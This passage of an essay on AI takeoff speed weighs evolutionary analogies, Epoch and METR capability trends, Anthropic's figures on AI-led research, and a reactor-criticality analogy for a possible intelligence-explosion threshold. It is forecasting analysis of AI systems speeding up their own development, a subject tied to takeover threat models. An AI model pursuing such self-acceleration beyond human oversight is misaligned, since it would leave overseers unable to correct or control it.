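Anson Ho reviewed these arguments in 2021 and found that many had the same form: evolution has some property, AI development resembles evolution, so AI will have that property too. The claim that AI development resembles evolution usually gets the least attention.

To examine it, Ho borrowed a distinction from the neuroscientist Steven Byrnes between an outer process that searches for a mind and the inner process that does the thinking. In nature, the outer process is natural selection and the inner one is the brain's own way of learning. In AI, the outer process is researchers' search for designs, and the inner one is how the resulting system learns and acts. Ho added a third level, the effects on the world. Christiano's reply is about the outer process, specifically what selection favors and what developers aim for. An argument that larger networks behave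 like larger brains is about the inner process. Humanity's control of the planet is an effect that could result from a change at either of the other levels.

Ho mainly argued that anyone using evolution this way should say which properties have to match and why those properties affect the speed of takeoff. He trusted evolutionary comparisons more as evidence that something is possible than as a source of numbers. By that standard, Yudkowsky's cautious 2008 claim is reasonable, but the eight-month calculation relies too heavily on the comparison.

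He also wanted people to specify what they are measuring. The efficiency of lighting in general has risen fairly smoothly, but that of light-emitting diodes rose sharply in the 1990s, decades after their invention. The same history can therefore look continuous or discontinuous, depending on what someone measures. AI could likewise improve steadily on tests while its effect on the economy jumped, or the reverse.

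Thresholds exist in biology. Ho mentions guinea pigs, in which a gradual change in an underlying trait can change the number of toes, but he doubts that such small cases reveal much about major events in evolution. He also sees no clear reason to expect a threshold in AI just because one occurred in our ancestors.

### What the measurements show

Two measures cover a long enough period to be useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single scale. METR's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes on half of its attempts.

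| Model | Date | Epoch index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | — |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | — | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | — | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | — |

The index rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, 12 between o1 and GPT-5, and 16 between GPT-5 and Astra. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth became about 90% faster after April 2024. An update from September 2026 put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress has accelerated, but nothing in these figures looks like a jump from chimpanzee to human ability within a few months.

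METR's figures also show acceleration. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reported that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Other groups later estimated the recent doubling time at around four months. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. More seriously, METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable because its test has too few long tasks. The best models have reached that limit, so a sudden change beyond it might not show up.

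Neither scale directly measures how useful a model is. A ten-point rise on the index might make little difference at one level and allow a model to replace a whole profession at another.

Anthropic has tried to measure the feedback that could produce a fast takeoff. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But it found no sustained doubling of its research speed due to AI. The percentages are uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

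The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem. If AI did a share s of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1/(1 − s) times as fast. With s at 26%, that is only 1.35 times as fast. Research would be twice as fast at 50%, 10 times as fast at 90%, and 100 times as fast at 99%.

Under this simple formula, a steady rise in the share of work that AI can do would speed up research modestly for a long time, then greatly as that share approached 100%, even if the AI's intelligence crossed no threshold. In practice, research would speed up less than the formula implies, because experiments take time and computing power is limited. Even so, a lack of dramatic acceleration in 2026 is weak evidence about what will happen once people do only a small part of the work.

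### Signs of a threshold

In 2008 Yudkowsky listed outcomes that would count against his view. He thought researchers were unlikely to push AI smoothly up to average human ability while it contributed little to its own improvement, and said this outcome would count somewhat against him. It is roughly what happened with many skills. He more firmly ruled out AI passing the level of a very smart human and continuing to improve smoothly without an explosion. That prediction remains open, because AI is far better than most people at mathematics but still worse at many other things.

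Hanson's expectations have a mixed record too. Several companies have produced models of similar ability within months of one another, as he would have predicted. But the leading systems are general models that write, program and prove theorems, which fits Yudkowsky's doubt that human-level skill would come from a large population of separate specialists.

If there is a real threshold, a small change in design or computation should suddenly improve many unrelated abilities. A jump on a single test is weaker evidence. For example, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply between March and September 2026, while the Epoch index stayed close to its trend. A convincing jump would have to hold up on private tests, with the same software around the model and the same computation per task. If the tests had not changed, a rise of 15 points on the Epoch index in a month or two would be hard to explain without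 a threshold.

If Christiano is right, weaker versions of each important ability should appear first and already be useful, and rivals should usually catch up within months. Gains should also roughly keep pace with the computation, data and research effort that go into them. Most of the record up to 2026 fits these predictions.

But a smooth record does not exclude a threshold further on, as Yudkowsky illustrated with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on the average number of further splits that each splitting atom caused. While that number was below 1, the reaction rose a little and levelled off whenever the team pulled out the control rod. At 1.0006, the intensity doubled every two minutes and would have kept climbing. A graph of the earlier trials would have shown little sign of this change, but Fermi could calculate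 in advance that the fifty-seventh layer of the pile would raise the number above 1.

No one can yet do the same calculation for AI, because no one knows how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one after the easier improvements have run out. Anthropic's figures on research speed are an early attempt to measure part of this. They would be more useful if outsiders made the ratings and other companies published the same numbers.
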